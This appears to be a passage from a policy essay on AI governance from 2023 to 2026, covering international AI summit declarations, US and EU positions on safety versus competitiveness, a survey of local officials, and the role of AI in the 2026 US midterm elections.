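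Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, whose passage on security recommends "industry-led voluntary measures" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). AI companies at the summit also voluntarily committed to publish anonymized data on how people use their systems and to test models in more languages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people discussed loss of control and other dangers in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome did not include these concerns (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

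| Summit | On catastrophe | On growth | Who endorsed the text | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" and problems of control | "Pro-innovation and proportionate" rules | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | UK AI Safety Institute, scientific review |
| Seoul, May 2024 | "Severe risks" from weapons and from AI that evades oversight | Innovation as a priority alongside safety | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU, ministers of 27 and the EU, but not China | Plans for cooperation between safety institutes |
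| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing | Innovation should "thrive" and drive industrial recovery | About 58 countries, including China but not the US or UK | A platform for public-interest AI, work on AI's energy use |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing | "Unprecedented potential" for development | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, UK, China and Russia | Investment pledges |

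The change may be partly due to more countries taking part. A text that Russia, Iran, Switzerland and the United States can all endorse is bound to be vague, and each host also chose its own theme. But wider participation doesn't explain why the Paris statement left out the thresholds that ministers had requested nine months earlier. And if Brakel is right, delegates were more worried in 2026 than before, even though they expressed less worry in their declaration.

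The investment announced in New Delhi was for building AI. India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country could expect more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, pledged $210 billion between them, but Reliance's share covers seven years and Adani's runs until 2035. Spread evenly, the two pledges come to a little over $50 billion in the first two years, so the minister's total looks optimistic. Even at that rate, about $25 billion a year, the two companies would spend more than ten times what donors to AI safety expected to give in 2026.

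### The case for "AI opportunity"

US Vice President J. D. Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued that restricting AI now would paralyze one of the most promising technologies in generations and unfairly benefit the companies already on top. He said excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He wanted the most powerful systems built in the United States with American chips, and he told other governments not to tighten the rules on American companies.

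Vice President JD Vance said in a speech that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). He also said that not all concerns about safety would "go out the window" (The Daily Signal, 2025). R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of risk-averse European regulation.

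Vance is right that caution can be expensive and that established companies sometimes use rules to protect themselves from competition. This is a good argument against a bad privacy law, which a later government can repeal after seeing its effect on small firms. It is a much weaker argument against precautions to prevent extinction, because extinction is permanent, while an industry that a government has held back for three years can still grow afterwards.

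Vance's Paris speech shows how large the expected gains had become. He cited an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, more than half of it in the United States. Five American companies' infrastructure plans for 2026 could exceed $700 billion, though the plans and the estimate may not cover the same things. Any government that considers a slowdown now has far more to give up than it did when Vance spoke.

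In New Delhi, many governments worried instead that they would get none of the gains. Nolan reports that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's computing infrastructure for AI. By Jones's reasoning, a summit with more poor countries could reasonably put growth first, but only if those countries shared in it, and many delegates doubted they would. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralized global oversight and suggested that these countries build on American technology. India meanwhile joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance to secure chip supplies and counter Chinese AI.

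### What officials say they expect

Officials may be more or less concerned about AI than the statements their governments sign suggest. Surveys of officials are rare, and the best one available is out of date. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys conducted by a polling organization, one of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and one of another 504 a year later, after ChatGPT had come out.

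Across both years, 83% of the officials expected AI to increase surveillance by 2050, and 69% expected more misinformation. The reported result closest to existential risk was that 56% thought AI would make war between great powers more likely. 38% expected AI to help the economy grow, 24% expected decline, and 22% said they didn't know. They were more pessimistic about jobs, with 48% expecting fewer and 17% expecting more. The officials' views were therefore closer to the public's than to those of AI executives, since most did not expect large economic gains to weigh against the risks.

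The share of officials who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% in that year. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%. Yet Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in the harms or benefits that officials expected, so the extra support apparently did not come from a belief that AI had become more dangerous, at least in the ways the survey measured. Perhaps regulating AI came to seem normal once everybody was talking about it. This is encouraging for people who want AI regulated, since it suggests that officials can come to support regulation without becoming more worried about AI.

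But it is easier to support AI rules in general than to agree on specific ones. Members of Congress introduced 181 bills about AI in 2023, up from 88 in 2022, but could not agree on a comprehensive law. In the survey, 54% of officials did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years, but three years later localities in ten states were voting on data centers.

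The results are weak evidence about Congress, because federal legislators have larger staffs, hear more from lobbyists and can see classified briefings. They might know more about extinction risk than a town councilor, or have stronger reasons not to act on it.

### Believing the warning and carrying on

A government should care about extinction far more than a company does, because it answers to people who would die. But suppose that slowing down alone would cost the United States $5 trillion in lost growth and influence, and that its rivals would carry on, so the total risk would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. The gain to Americans would be

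$$0.1\% \times \$10 \text{ million} \times 340 \text{ million} = \$3.4 \text{ trillion},$$

which is less than the cost. A president who counts only American lives would continue. Across the whole world, with every life valued equally, the same reduction is worth about 24 times as much, or more than $80 trillion, but foreigners do not vote in American elections. If the rivals stopped too and the risk fell by a full point, Americans alone would gain $34 trillion. With these invented numbers, an agreement is worth a great deal and acting alone is a mistake.

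Timing also discourages governments from slowing AI development, because the lost growth would show up in the next quarter's figures, with an election coming. If a slowdown prevented a catastrophe, nobody could prove that one would have happened without it.

American officials rely heavily on the argument about rivals, particularly China. Vance wants to "safeguard America's advantage". According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), major donors to the industry's campaign groups also argue that regulation at home helps China. This justifies racing only if China would be unwilling to stop even if the United States did. The summits provide almost no evidence of whether that is true, because neither country gave anything up by endorsing the declarations. China endorsed those from Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, and the United States endorsed those from Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi. An offer of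 limits that each side could check would test China's willingness to stop.

The government's own complaints about China also weaken the argument. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). An unnamed American official later told Reuters that Washington saw this as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). If so, slower progress in the United States would also slow China, because its companies would have less to copy. Chinese progress probably wouldn't stop, since two people familiar with Chinese developers called distillation one factor among several. But an official who believes China depends on American models can't easily claim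 that an American slowdown would make no difference to it.

A lead in AI can also be a reason for caution. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that is far ahead can take full precautions and still win, while one that is barely ahead can't. Officials who are confident of America's lead could accept a smaller one in exchange for more safety, but they mostly talk about keeping the lead they have.

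### President Trump's autumn

Donald Trump changed his tone about the danger of AI in the autumn of 2026, but his policy changed much less. On September 14, six days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On October 4 he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026).

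In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management. He added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

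The last two statements are consistent if he meant guardrails that companies choose for themselves, as in the New Delhi declaration, which his government had endorsed, but it is unclear whether he did. The position he reached by late November is harder to argue with than his original one. A convincing demonstration might persuade someone who calls the danger a hoax, but it wouldn't be enough for someone who already accepts the danger and rules out strong regulation because a rival might get ahead. That person would also need a convincing agreement with the rival.

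### Europe's fear of falling behind

The European Union has pursued both AI safety and competitiveness. Its AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in 2024, is the most comprehensive AI law in the world, according to Hatz and colleagues. But when EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin on November 13, 2026, they talked about competitiveness. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, described plans for seven large computing centers at a cost of about €30 billion. She thought Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty.

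Amazon alone plans to invest $220 billion this year. In late November the EU's envoy for industrial AI warned that Europe could fall further behind, and proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030 (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*, 2026).

Europe can build computing centers and keep its law, so the plans alone don't mean it is retreating from safety. But they suggest that a government still faces pressure to compete after passing a strict law. The law may even add to that pressure, because critics can blame it whenever a company succeeds elsewhere.

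### Whether the alarm reached the ballot

On November 3, eight weeks after Coxon's post, Americans elected a new Congress. Candidates of both parties who campaigned on AI focused on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Jobs and children had also ranked highest in the Seismic Foundation's message test, and extinction had ranked last. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews nicknamed her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won a Senate seat.

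Voters went against the data center industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Goldman Sachs told investors to expect temporary bans that could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). If that happens, anger about electricity bills and similar issues may slow AI more than three years of warnings about extinction did. A slowdown would not necessarily make AI safer, since companies could build abroad or do more of the same work with the chips they have.

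Two networks of campaign groups fought over AI directly. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. By Gage's count, the industry's groups spent $27.9 million for or against candidates, while safety groups and populist critics of AI spent $44.4 million.

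Leading the Future and Public First had their most expensive fight in a Democratic primary in New York. The industry-backed Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, its largest outlay in a close race, but Graham lost the general election. All 11 candidates opposed by populist groups also lost. These results are less informative than they look, because most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, and Republicans in general did very badly that year.

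Win rates also depend on which races a group picks. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the main cryptocurrency group claimed a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The populists' perfect record in 11 races would be impressive if those races were close and voters in them had heard about AI.

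Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the overall result of the 2026 midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centers helped Democrats win, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) takes a middle view, that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption.

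An NBC exit poll seems to support Chow. Gage reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. In The Argument's poll five months earlier, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Opinion may have shifted after September, but the different questions probably explain much of the gap. The exit poll did not make voters choose between AI and other issues. It also combined AI with data centers, so someone who cared only about the price of electricity could say yes. Comparing similar districts where candidates did and did not campaign on AI would better settle the disagreement.

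None of this evidence shows that many people voted to reduce the risk of extinction. A few candidates ran on AI safety, and others won by campaigning on complaints that could lead to safety rules. That may be enough to change the law, because legislators can pass stricter rules than their voters had in mind.

### What the new Congress could do

The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. WilmerHale expects AI to top their agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The Massachusetts congresswoman Lori Trahan argued on December 1 that voters had backed guardrails for AI and that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver them (*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan, 2026). The Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran wrote an essay for the same series, *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*, whose title frames safety as a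 way of running the race.

Hashim thinks strong legislation is now much more likely. Irwin and colleagues expect Democrats to split over it, because the party won with many kinds of candidate and little consensus. Legislators who owe their seats to anger about data centers may prefer a ban on building them to outside tests of frontier models. They could support Amodei's plan for binding limits on frontier companies, but they could also argue that it serves those companies.

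They also need either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, which takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. By Hashim's count on the morning after the election, Democrats could end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. Even with every Democrat in favor, overriding a veto of a law that Trump regarded as "robust regulation" would take 11 senators and 29 representatives from outside the party.
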